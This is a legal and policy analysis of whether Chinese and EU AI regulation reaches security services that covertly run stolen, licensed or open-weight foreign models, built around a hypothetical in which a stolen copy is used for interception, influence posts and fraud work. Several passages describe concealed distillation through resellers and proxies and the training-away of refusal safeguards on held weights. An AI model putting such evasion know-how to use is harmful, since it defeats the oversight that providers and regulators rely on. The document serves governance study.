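# Whether national AI regulation reaches covert security-service use of foreign AI models

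## What covert use of a foreign model means, and who could review it

A security service uses a foreign AI model covertly when it runs a model built by a company in another country and hides this from the public, the company and often other parts of its own state. "Security service" here means a civilian or military state body for intelligence, counter-intelligence or covert operations. The service may have paid for access to the model, downloaded it or stolen it.

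National AI laws mostly place duties on companies that supply AI products and services, and on the hospitals, banks and public offices that use them. Most also contain a national-security exclusion, a clause that exempts national-security activity and often defence. For example, China's main rules concern AI services offered to the public, and the EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Whether such laws reach a model used covertly depends partly on their wording and partly on whether anyone with the authority to review its use would learn of it.

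*Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a study published in November 2026 by the British campaign group Privacy International, describes intelligence agencies as using AI almost entirely in secret, apparently to map relationships between people, track and predict movement, and pick out targets. The group relied on leaked documents, procurement notices and the agencies' own guarded statements, so its account of particular uses is tentative. It is more certain that the United Kingdom, its main example, exempts its intelligence agencies from many of the rules the country does make.

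### Model weights, and why a copy runs without its developer

A trained AI model consists mainly of numbers, called weights. RAND, an American research institute, uses the term for all the learnable parameters a model gets from training on massive datasets. To answer a request, a computer converts the text into numbers and combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. The result is a probability for each possible next piece of text. The computer picks one piece, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

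Anyone with a model's weights, a program that applies them in the right order, and enough specialised chips can run the model without the developer's involvement. A copy on a server with no internet connection works as well as the original, and the developer receives no signal that it is running.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who steals the weights gets the model's abilities without doing the research, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out. According to Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a company can keep weights as a single digital object on secured servers, while its know-how is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. This makes weights easier to guard, but it also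 means that one successful intrusion can yield the whole model.

A company that runs its own model can check who its customers are, log and filter their requests, and close their accounts. It has none of these controls over a copy of the weights that someone else runs. The copy keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, because that training is part of the weights, but whoever holds the weights can remove it by training the model further.

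### Four ways to obtain a foreign model

The most familiar form is hosted access, in which the model stays on servers belonging to its developer or a cloud company and users send requests over the internet. A security service can open an account like anybody else, presumably under another name, but the provider can see its requests and cut them off. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a provider detecting and stopping misuse in this way. Operators had been manipulating the company's models since early July to extract their protected reasoning, the internal working that a model does before it answers. OpenAI identified and disrupted the campaign, which it judged consistent with adversarial distillation, the unauthorised use of one model's outputs to train or improve another. Distillation can produce an imitation of a model,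 but the weights do not leave the developer's servers.

A provider that sees the traffic may still not know who is behind it. A joint advisory issued by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026 described how AI companies based in China concealed their distillation. The companies spread their requests over several cloud providers, went through resellers whose systems automatically obscure details about the user, and used a grey market of proxies to get around geographic restrictions. The advisory is about commercial firms, but a security service could use the same methods.

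A licence gives the service more privacy. The developer agrees to let its model run inside the customer's secure network or a contractor's. In late 2024 the American company Anthropic made its model Claude available on a platform run by the software firm Palantir and cleared up to "secret". According to Scientific American, Claude was by public accounts the first large language model inside classified systems. Anthropic and the US Department of Defense later disagreed over terms. The department wanted to use AI for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic said it wanted to keep serving the department with two safeguards in place. Its usage policies ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

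In the litigation that followed, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it cannot see how its models are used or shut them down once the Pentagon has deployed them, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since the department had labelled it a supply chain risk on the ground that it was interfering in military uses of its technology. Still, the claim fits how a deployed copy of a model works. A licensor normally knows its customer and the terms, but may know nothing about the use. Here the customer was also the developer's own government. A foreign service that wanted to stay hidden would have to sign through a front company, and the developer would then also be wrong about who its customer was.

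The service can use an open-weight model, such as Llama from the American company Meta or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, without a contract with the developer, because the developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so a service that uses an open model need not settle for a weak one. The developer cannot recall the model after release, because copies remain on other people's machines even if a hosting website takes the files down. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers also lose the ability to monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that users can alter the model, host it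 independently and pass it on where the developer cannot see them.

Hardware limits this freedom somewhat. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites guidance from the Chinese company Moonshot, which recommends running its open-weight model Kimi K3 on sixty-four or more linked accelerators, the chips that do the calculation. Most users of the largest open models will therefore rent accelerators from a cloud company, which can verify customers and keep logs, but a security service with its own data centre does not have to.

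Theft differs from the other routes because the developer never meant the weights to leave. The developer or its country's counter-intelligence service may notice the intrusion. If neither does, perhaps nobody outside the thief's organisation will know that a second copy exists. Even a developer that discovers the break-in can't see what happens afterwards. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights, and none appears to have come to light since. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a competent service would leave little trace and a company might prefer not to announce its loss.

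There are also reasons to think that a capable state could do it. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported in November that foreign spies were targeting AI companies, which were recruiting from the American agencies in response. In early December, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) reported a finding that neither company has sufficient protection against sophisticated state-backed attacks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, gives more detail second-hand, from a *Financial Times* story. Two unnamed people placed both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights. Level 3 should keep out criminal syndicates, but only levels 4 and 5 are meant to withstand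 state-backed attackers. Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. However, according to Faisal, Anthropic's own August risk report had acknowledged that its safeguards did not then cover nation-state attackers using previously unknown software flaws.

### Regulators and oversight bodies

Two kinds of public authority might review a security service's use of AI, and they have different jobs.

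General AI laws are enforced by regulators, such as the Cyberspace Administration of China and the market surveillance authorities that police product rules in EU member states. These regulators deal with companies and ordinary users of AI, and many did so before any AI law existed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Four in five of the authorities it mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many different tasks. Where duties existed, they fell mostly on those who buy or deploy AI, on online platforms, and on firms already supervised for other reasons. Financial and medical regulators do not usually supervise spy agencies.

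An oversight body, such as an inspector-general, a commissioner, a court or a parliamentary committee, checks whether a security service obeys the law. Its members or staff often have access to secrets that a regulator would never see. But they usually apply the law on surveillance, covert operations or public spending, and they may have no mandate to enforce an AI statute. When citizens hear that "the authorities" supervise AI, it therefore matters which authority is meant, because the one that knows the AI rules may have no access to the security service.

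Both kinds of body also belong to one state. The regulator in the developer's country cannot send inspectors to a foreign intelligence headquarters.

### Scope, power and knowledge

Whether review is possible depends on scope, power and knowledge. Scope is whether a rule covers both the user and the activity. Power is whether some body may lawfully demand documents, enter premises, question staff or test the system. Knowledge is whether that body would learn that there is something to inspect.

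In ordinary life, scope, power and knowledge go together, and people rarely notice that they are separate. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that ranks emergency patients by urgency, in a country whose AI law covers medical uses. The law has scope because it places duties on the supplier and the hospital. The health regulator has power because it may ask for the technical file, visit the ward and run tests. It also has several sources of knowledge. The supplier advertises the system and files papers before selling it. The hospital has a contract, and its nurses have attended training. If the system ranks a patient too low and she is harmed, her family can complain, and the hospital itself may have to report the incident.

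Outside the hospital example, a case can meet some of the tests and fail others. A government may issue binding instructions on how its agencies use AI but give no outside body the right to check compliance, which meets the test of scope but not of power. A parliamentary committee may be able to question the head of a service about its computers even though no AI rule applies to them. A company whose model weights were stolen may know of the theft but have no right to inspect anything in the country where the copy is running.

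Schwab and colleagues found that such gaps are common even for civilian AI. Only 22 percent of the provisions in their survey were in binding law, so a document that mentions a subject often creates no enforceable duty. Almost every body set up to evaluate models lacked the authority to act on its findings. Prohibitions addressed how people use a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement comes only after harm. That can work in a hospital, where the harmed patient or her family is likely to notice, but it works much less well when a stranger reads someone's messages, because the victim is less likely to find out.

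### The example of State A and State B

The following case is hypothetical and describes no known event. The two countries are unnamed so that readers can substitute different real laws for State B's and see what changes.

A company in State A has trained a powerful AI model and has not released it. The foreign-intelligence service of State B breaks into the company's network, copies the weights and installs them on its own servers in State B. It tells neither the company nor the public, and only a few officials in its own government know. Nobody has offered the model for sale or for public use in State B. The service then gives it three tasks.

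The first task is to sort intercepted messages. The model translates them, groups them by subject and marks the few that an analyst should read. This is core intelligence work, and a national-security exclusion is more likely to cover it than either of the other tasks. If it does, any limits would come mainly from State B's surveillance law, which might require a warrant for the interception but not regulate the software that reads the messages. The people who wrote the messages will probably never find out.

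The second task is to write posts for a covert influence campaign, in which invented people argue on social media for positions that suit State B. The security service does not offer the model to anyone, but the model's output reaches the public, so a rule on published content might apply even though a rule on AI services does not. Lawyers could also disagree about whether swaying opinion, at home or abroad, is a national-security purpose. Platforms and outside researchers might discover the posts, but they are much less likely to learn which model produced them, because a security service running its own copy can leave out the watermarks and labels that a commercial provider might add.

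The third task is to help the police with a fraud case. Detectives bring bank records to the service, and the model looks for suspicious transfers. Investigating fraud is ordinary law enforcement, which some AI laws regulate closely, and lending the model to the police makes it part of a dual-use system, one that serves both national security and other purposes. If State B's exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for national security, the police work may bring the system back under the law. Whether the law then covers only the fraud analysis or the other two tasks as well depends on how it defines a system and its purpose. If the fraud case goes to court, a defence lawyer can ask how the police found the transfers, but may get no useful answer if the police file credits an unnamed analyst.

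## China's rules on AI services offered to the public

If State B is China, the first law to check is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover models that produce text, images, audio or video. The official text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), names the heads of the internet regulator and six other ministries and agencies. Those six include the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, but not the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

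The Measures have no national-security exclusion, but they still leave out most intelligence work because their coverage depends on who receives the service. The EU's exclusion is instead based on a system's purpose.

### Article 2, clause by clause

The first paragraph of Article 2 applies the Measures to the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China for generating text, images, audio, video or other content.

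A *service* needs a provider and a user. Article 22 defines the provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI to provide such a service, including through a programming interface that lets other companies' software call the model. The user is whoever generates content with it. The definition of a provider has no exception for state bodies, so a ministry could be one. Inside Privacy (2023), a law-firm blog, pointed out that in theory the definition could cover everyone in the supply chain, from the model's developer to the company that offers it to consumers. One could even argue that a security agency's computer department provides a service to the agency's own analysts.

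The next condition, that the service be offered *to the public*, is an obstacle to that argument. The Measures do not define the public, and Inside Privacy expected regulators to decide case by case. In practice, Chinese lawyers distinguish between people inside an organisation and people outside it. In *企业AI备案了吗？*, a guide for companies from the law firm Jincheng Tongda, 朱 and 吕 (2026) write that the Measures in principle do not apply to a question-answering tool that a company runs in a closed environment for its own staff. If the company puts the same function into an app or website for customers, it may become a provider, even though another firm runs the model.

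*Within the territory* refers to where the audience is. The Cyberspace Administration used the same phrase in its December 2025 draft on AI that imitates human personality. *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (贾 and 龙, 2026) noted that the phrase did not limit providers to Chinese ones and could cover services supplied from abroad. By the same logic, a service that a Chinese body offers only to people in other countries would fall outside the Measures.

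Under the second paragraph of Article 2, other state rules on the use of generative AI services in news publishing, film and television production, and artistic creation take precedence over the Measures. Under the third, the Measures do not apply when industry associations, enterprises, education and research institutions, public cultural bodies and related professional bodies research, develop and use the technology without providing a service to the public.

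The draft that the regulator published in April 2023 did not contain this third paragraph. Cai's side-by-side comparison, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (2023), shows that the draft applied to those who developed or used generative AI products to serve the public in China, and that the final text drops the word for "develop". PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) also reads the draft as covering those who served the public directly or indirectly, and the final text as covering only those who do so directly. According to Duan, Cai and Jin's *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (2023), the change relieved companies that had worried about using AI internally to work more efficiently. These accounts of the change do not mention security services. The draft already required a service to the public, so it probably would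 not have reached their internal use either.

According to Cai's comparison, the draft made providers responsible for the lawful origin of their training data. Article 7 of the final text also requires lawful sources for the underlying model. Weights copied in a break-in can hardly meet that requirement, but it applies only to providers, which excludes a security service that keeps the model to itself.

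### Why the list of exempt bodies does not bring security organs in

The third paragraph of Article 2 does not mention security organs, the police, the army or government departments. A lawyer could argue that the drafters exempted internal use only by the bodies they listed, so the Measures apply to internal use by a security service.

This argument has some merit. Lawyers usually assume that a clause has some effect, and the third paragraph would have none if the first already left out all non-public use. PwC thought the list was so specific that it might be meant to leave room for separate legislation on those kinds of body. The Chinese list ends with the word *deng*, usually translated "etc.", but Chinese drafters also use the word to close a complete list. Even an open list might extend only to similar civilian bodies.

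The argument fails because an exception can only remove something the main rule covers. The first paragraph covers only services to the public, so internal use needs no exemption. PwC also concluded that supply to anyone other than the public falls outside the Measures, whether or not the supplier is one of the listed bodies, and said the drafting was not precise enough. The third paragraph makes most sense as reassurance for the companies and universities that had commented on the draft.

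The duties that the Measures place on providers support the same conclusion. A provider must sign agreements with registered users, disclose whom its service is for, and set up a portal for complaints. An intelligence service could not sensibly do any of this for a secret tool with no outside users.

Later official guidance also treats a state body according to what it does. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued jointly with the state planning agency, tell government departments to comply with the Measures when they provide AI services. A tax office that opens a chatbot to taxpayers therefore has to follow the Measures, and a security service that offered one to the public would have to as well.

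On the better reading, the Measures do not cover sorting intercepted messages with the copied model. Even if a court held that they did, little would change, because Article 19 obliges "providers" to cooperate with inspections, and a body that runs a model for itself would still not be a provider.

### What a covered service must do

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The April draft would have required both from everyone offering generative AI to the public. The final text does not specify which services these are. Drawing on other Chinese rules, Inside Privacy suggested that they include forums, blogs, chat rooms and public accounts, where people can express opinions or organise.

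In practice, a company that offers its own model files the service with the national regulator, while a company whose product directly calls a model someone else has already filed registers the product with the regulator's local branch. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had been filed and 955 applications registered by 31 October 2026. 朱 and 吕 give figures of 868 and 530 for six months earlier. Each product must show its users the name of the model and its filing or registration number.

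朱 and 吕 write that a company normally has to file if it puts an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers and offers it to the Chinese public. It may also have to file again after substantially retraining a filed model, although no published rule sets a threshold for how much retraining is needed. A filing usually covers the model's origin, data and risk controls in more detail than a registration does. A front company that offered State A's stolen model to the public would have to lie about the model's origin in the filing or not file at all.

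A national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, adds detailed safety requirements for these services. In a note to its translation, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, questions how enforceable the stricter parts are, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China.

Article 19 lets regulators inspect a covered service and require its provider to explain its training data and algorithms and to give technical help. Inspectors must keep any state secrets they learn confidential, so the drafters apparently expected some inspections to involve such secrets. Article 21 refers to the penalties in other laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, criticize the provider publicly, and order it to correct the fault or suspend the service. The final text omits the draft's fines of 10,000 to 100,000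 yuan.

Under Article 20, if an AI service provided from abroad breaks Chinese law, the national internet regulator notifies "the relevant organs", which take technical and other necessary measures. Duan and colleagues understand this chiefly as a power to block foreign websites and apps that serve the Chinese public. They add that a Chinese company that builds a foreign model into a product for the public can itself be punished under Article 21. Inside Privacy noted that Article 20 does not allow Chinese regulators to audit the foreign provider, and that the Measures do not expressly forbid people in China from using a foreign service.

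Article 20 does not apply to a stolen copy on a server in China, because no service crosses the border. If the security service instead used a hosted model through a disguised account, there would be traffic to block, but the recipient would still not be the public.

### Enforcement against services built on foreign models

Chinese authorities have acted repeatedly against people who sell or resell access to foreign models. The first large removal of apps came just before the Measures took effect. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) reports that on 31 July 2023 a leading app-store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. The operator told the developers that they lacked the licences needed to operate in China. It cited earlier rules on synthetic media, so the removal is evidence more of the wider licensing system than of the Measures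 themselves.

The regulator later publicly named agents who helped people in China reach ChatGPT, according to Digital Watch's *China cracks down on unauthorised ChatGPT access*. Local authorities had also penalised several website operators for offering such services without authorisation. Regulators in Chongqing separately punished four providers under the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law, according to MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations*. MLex does not say whether the providers' models were foreign.

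By 2026 much of the trade had moved to relay services, which offer many models through one connection. They give Chinese developers access to systems such as Claude and GPT, which do not officially support users in mainland China. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reported that in June the Ministry of State Security warned developers about these services, citing leaks, weak encryption and unauthorised transfers of data abroad. The ministry acknowledged that some relay operators were legitimate.

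The Epoch Times' *中共封杀海外AI中转站 运营者称遭警察传唤* (2026) reported in August that several relays had stopped or reduced their connections to GPT and Claude. Its evidence of police action is too weak to rely on, because the newspaper is hostile to the Chinese Communist Party and its source was a circulating screenshot in which one operator said that the Hangzhou police had summoned and punished him.

A national campaign that began in April 2026 made failure to file one of the first faults to be corrected. By July the authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). That total covers every kind of violation, and Xinhua does not say how many products used foreign models. The regulator opened a special channel for public complaints, and Huawei's app store began checking whether apps had filed. 朱 and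 吕 describe a company that thought it was safe because it only called a model that another firm had filed. The local regulator disagreed and made the company fix the problem.

The people and companies in these reports were offering products or services to others, and the authorities could find them through app stores, websites and complaints. None of these channels would lead an inspector to a model on a security service's internal network.

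### A police contractor, an internal chatbot and influence posts

If a Chinese software company builds the fraud tool from the third task in the example and sells it to the police, the sale falls outside the Measures on PwC's reading, because the police are a single customer and not the public. "Public" is undefined, so a regulator could try a broader reading, but detectives who use a tool at work closely resemble the employees in the example given by 朱 and 吕. The analysis is the same even though investigating fraud is ordinary police work and not espionage.

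The answer changes if the company also sells the tool to any bank that signs up on its website, or if the police put it into an app through which citizens report scams. People outside the police could then generate content with the model, and the provider would have to file or register it. The provider might be the company, the police, or both.

Government buyers might require a product to be filed even where the law does not. Under the 2025 guidelines, departments should adopt only filed products for common tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents. For specialised work, such as assisted law enforcement, the guidelines allow models trained on expert knowledge and particular data. A police force buying a fraud tool might therefore not ask for a filing number.

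An internal chatbot for officials is an easier case, because officials who use their own department's system are staff and the Measures do not apply. The number of users does not change this, even though the guidelines encourage provinces to run models centrally and supply them to the offices below, and such a system could have more users than many commercial apps. The guidelines also tell departments to follow the Measures when "providing AI large model services", without adding "to the public", so a cautious department might file a chatbot that it supplies to other departments. But the guidelines are, by their own description, orientation and basic reference, which makes them a weak basis for extending the Measures beyond their wording.

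Article 2 probably does not cover the influence posts, although they are a harder case because the public reads what the model writes. An account full of AI-written posts could be described as a service that supplies generated text to the public, but Article 22 defines users as those who use the service to generate content, and people who only see a post do not generate anything. They also have no agreement with the security service and do not know that a model is involved. If the audience is abroad, the territorial condition is not met either.

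The April draft came slightly closer to covering this kind of activity, because it would have required providers to suspend users who engaged in online hype or malicious posting and commenting. The final text mentions only illegal activities. Both versions depend on a provider monitoring its users, and a security service that runs its own copy of a model has no provider to monitor it.

Rules on published content are more likely to reach covert use, because posts aimed at a Chinese audience could break them and platforms might delete those posts. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that since September 2025 China has required AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry visible or embedded identifiers. The second phase of the 2026 campaign was also to target "water armies", groups of fake or paid accounts that post in bulk. By early September the authorities had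 removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts. The same reports do not mention any action against a state body, and deleting a post would not give the regulator access to the model used to write it.

### Other Chinese law on the security organs' own use

The 2025 guidelines address "government departments at all levels" and neither name nor exempt the security organs. They call for testing before launch, monitoring in use, and regular log audits, but set no penalties and give no outside body the right to check. The uses they list are mostly administrative, such as handling paperwork, inspecting bridges and forecasting market risks.

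Secrecy rules matter more for intelligence work. Under the guidelines, departments may not put state secrets into unclassified models, and they must follow the national secrecy authority's requirements when using AI in classified systems. Intercepted messages would presumably be on a classified system, so the authority might have a say in how the service installs the copied model. But its job is to prevent leaks, not to judge whether the service stole the model or treats the people in the messages fairly.

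Article 26 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires intelligence institutions to set up strict supervision and security review of their own staff. Article 27 gives individuals and organisations the right to report abuses of power, and the organ that receives a report must investigate promptly and tell the complainant the result. On paper, these provisions allow for review without relying on any AI rule. But only someone who knows of an abuse can report it, and an official who knew about the copied model would have to complain to another part of the same state.

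The Data Security Law of 2021 leaves the handling of data that involves state secrets to the law on state secrets, and the protection of military data to rules made by the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. If the service in the example were military, the commission would therefore set the data rules for a service under its own command.

None of these provisions creates a reviewer outside the party-state. Giving the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, a wider role would not create one either, because it is also the office of a central Communist Party commission and issues notices under both names.

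A general AI law could change the position. PwC noted in 2023 that the government had put one on that year's legislative plan. In November 2026 the Chinese outlet ifeng reported that the state planning agency had promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could cover development and internal use, which the Measures leave out. Whether they would bind a security service depends on whether the new law, like the Measures, applies only to services offered to the public, and whether it expressly excludes national security.

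## The EU AI Act's exclusion of national security purposes

The EU AI Act covers much of the internal use that China's Measures leave out, because its duties apply to deployers as well as suppliers. A deployer is any person, company or public authority that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. A member state's security service fits this definition even if only its own staff use the system. Most intelligence work is still exempt under Article 2(3), which excludes systems according to their purpose.

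Through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no change to Article 2(3).

### The three subparagraphs of Article 2(3)

Under the first subparagraph, the Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law and does not affect the member states' powers over national security, whatever type of body they entrust with the work. This repeats the division of powers in Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state alone. The subparagraph does not list any systems or activities, so it gives little guidance on whether the Act covers a particular model.

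The second subparagraph excludes an AI system from the Act "where and in so far" as somebody places it on the market, puts it into service or uses it, and does so exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These three acts are alternatives, so each must be assessed separately. If an American company sells a chatbot to European businesses and a security service buys it for intelligence work, the company must follow the Act because it has placed a civilian product on the market, but the service's use falls outside the Act.

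Recital 24, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* prints beside Article 2, confirms this result. Recitals are the explanatory introduction to an EU law, and courts use them to interpret its articles. The exclusion also applies "with or without modification", so a security service does not lose it by retraining a model not to refuse requests.

Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU when someone uses their system's output in the Union. Recital 22 explains that an EU company could otherwise send its data abroad, have a high-risk system process it there, and get back only the result. The third subparagraph of Article 2(3) exempts systems outside the EU from this rule if their output is used in the Union only for military, defence or national security purposes. A member state's security service can therefore receive an AI-written analysis from a foreign partner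 without bringing the partner's system under the Act.

### Purpose, and the word "exclusively"

*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission understands the exclusion. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities are likely to use them as a starting point.

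According to the guidelines, the exclusion depends on the system's purposes or uses, not on who carries out the activity. It therefore covers a private contractor that does intelligence work for a member state, but not a security service that uses AI for other purposes.

The Commission relies on the Court's 2020 definition of national security as the state's primary interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures. Under the guidelines, road safety and the administration of justice are not national security. Police work, including preventing threats to public security, also falls within the Act.

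National security is hard to separate from public security. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out that EU law defines the two in similar terms and that terrorism and cyberattacks can belong to both. The EU's Court of Justice distinguishes them by the nature and seriousness of the threat. She takes this to mean that a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, while public security concerns general and permanent risks. A developer can't apply this test when it puts a product on the market, because it doesn't know what threats its customers will face.

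The word "exclusively" matters when a system has more than one purpose. If a company offers a face-recognition system to both police forces and intelligence agencies, Recital 24 places that system within the Act, and the company must make it comply. The Commission calls this a dual-use system. A system built only for intelligence can also come under the Act if somebody later uses it, even temporarily, for law enforcement or another civilian purpose. Whoever uses it for the new purpose must make sure that it complies and, under the guidelines, should do so before the use begins.

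The Commission says that a security agency may go on using a system for national security purposes even when the system falls within the Act, and that this use remains outside the Act. It rejects the stricter reading, under which a single police search would end the exclusion for everything else the system does. Its example is an intelligence agency that gathers intelligence with real-time biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance as they pass a camera. The Act tightly restricts police use of the same technology. The Commission's reading follows Recital 24 closely and gives meaning to the words "in so far". Under it, a service that lets the police use its model does not bring its intelligence work under the AI regulator's oversight.

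The exclusion does not cover the EU's own security bodies. The guidelines place the activities of Europol (the EU police agency) and Frontex (the EU border agency) within the Act.

### Whether a stolen model is ever on the market or in service

The exclusion matters only if the Act would otherwise apply, and a stolen model that nobody has released fits its categories badly.

Placing on the market means the first supply of a system or model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. In the example, State A's company has not supplied the model to anyone, and the service that stole the weights keeps them for itself. On the ordinary meaning of the words, the theft does not place the model on the market. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose AI models apply to providers that place such models on the market, so the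 service would not have those duties either.

Putting into service is broader because it requires no commercial activity. It covers supplying a system for a deployer's first use or "for own use in the Union" for its intended purpose. The Commission reads this as including systems that an organisation develops and uses in-house, such as a scoring system that a public authority builds to predict fraud by household allowance recipients. An intelligence service in a member state does something similar when it installs copied weights, connects them to its databases and gives its analysts an interface.

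The service could object that it is not a provider. The Act defines a provider as somebody who develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name or trademark. The service did not develop the model, but it did build the system around it, and the Act treats models and systems separately. The Act also defines a "downstream provider", who integrates a model into a system. That definition mentions models that the provider supplies itself and models that another entity supplies under a contract. A service that stole the model has no contract, so on a very literal reading the definition might not fit. But it would be strange if stealing a model freed the service from duties that a paying customer would have.

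The Act could also apply through Article 2(1)(b), which covers deployers located in the Union and does not say that their systems must have been on the market. But the Commission understands "use" as use after a system has been placed on the market or put into service, so the question is again whether the security service put the system into service.

A related issue is whether the Act covers models that AI companies use only internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls this an open question and examines arguments based on putting into service, placing on the market, the position of deployers and the use of outputs in the Union. He also considers the exclusions for research. One, Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development before a system enters service. It might exempt a security service while its engineers test the stolen copy, but it would stop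 applying once analysts relied on the system for real work.

A member state's security service probably puts a system into service when it starts using the copy. If so, its intelligence work falls outside the Act only because of the national-security exclusion.

The exclusion mentions AI systems but not AI models. The research exclusions in the same article mention both, so the omission may have been deliberate. A company that sold a general-purpose model to several defence ministries might therefore still have to meet the duties that apply to models, although it could argue that the first subparagraph protects such sales. The difference hardly affects the stolen copy, because nobody has placed it on the market as a model and analysts need an interface to work with it. The European Commission's help desk for the Act, in an answer about AI agents, treats an interface as a component that normally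 turns a model into a system. Once the security service has added one, the exclusion can apply to the whole system.

### The three tasks in an EU member state

If State B belongs to the EU, the exclusion covers sorting intercepted messages as long as the interception serves national security. The model's origin makes no difference, because Article 2(3) does not require the service to have obtained the system lawfully.

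Whether the exclusion covers the influence campaign depends on the campaign's aim. Posts that warn citizens about a foreign attempt to sabotage an election could protect the state's essential functions, but posts that help a minister keep office could not, even if the security service wrote and classified them. Many real campaigns would fall between these cases, such as an effort to turn opinion in a neighbouring country against a pipeline. Article 2(3) sets up no procedure for confirming the purpose in advance.

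If the campaign does not serve national security, the most relevant rule is the ban in Article 5(1)(a) on harmful manipulation. It applies to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. An investigator would also have to show all of the following:

- The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
- They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
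- They lead people to decisions that they would not otherwise have taken.
- Significant harm results or is reasonably likely.

Fake personas arguing on social media are plainly deceptive, but connecting their posts to particular decisions and to significant harm would be much harder. Article 50(2) is a simpler rule. It requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificial. The security service would count as a provider if it had put its own system into service, and hidden marks in its posts would help outsiders expose the campaign.

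The fraud case falls within the Act. The Act's definition of law enforcement includes work that others do on behalf of the police, so the service cannot avoid the Act by keeping the model on its own computers and handing over only the results. It is less clear who the deployer is. For the Commission, the deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used. The service could be the deployer if detectives only hand over the bank records and wait for the results. The police could also be the deployer, because an organisation keeps that role when outsiders operate a system on its behalf and under its control.

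Article 5(1)(d) bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. A search through actual transfers for signs of a known fraud probably falls outside the ban, since it starts from facts about a crime. It might still be high-risk, a category that includes several law enforcement uses. Constantino and van der Linden (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* that a military system turned to civilian use would probably be high-risk. It would then need to meet all the high-risk requirements and carry a CE marking, which shows conformity with EU product rules. They doubt that anyone can guarantee compliance.

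Compliance is even less likely if the model is stolen. The Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, but a security service that copied only the weights would lack the developer's training and testing records and could not ask for them without revealing the theft.

### The same tasks in a country outside the EU

If State B is outside the EU and runs the copy on its own territory, it does not place the model on the EU market or put it into service there. The Act can then apply only if the output is used in the Union.

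Sorted messages that stay with analysts in State B have no such connection, even if Europeans wrote them, because the Act's trigger is where the output is used, and the original messages are inputs. If State B's officers used the output at a station in an EU capital, that would arguably be use in the Union, but the third subparagraph would exclude it as long as the only purpose was national security.

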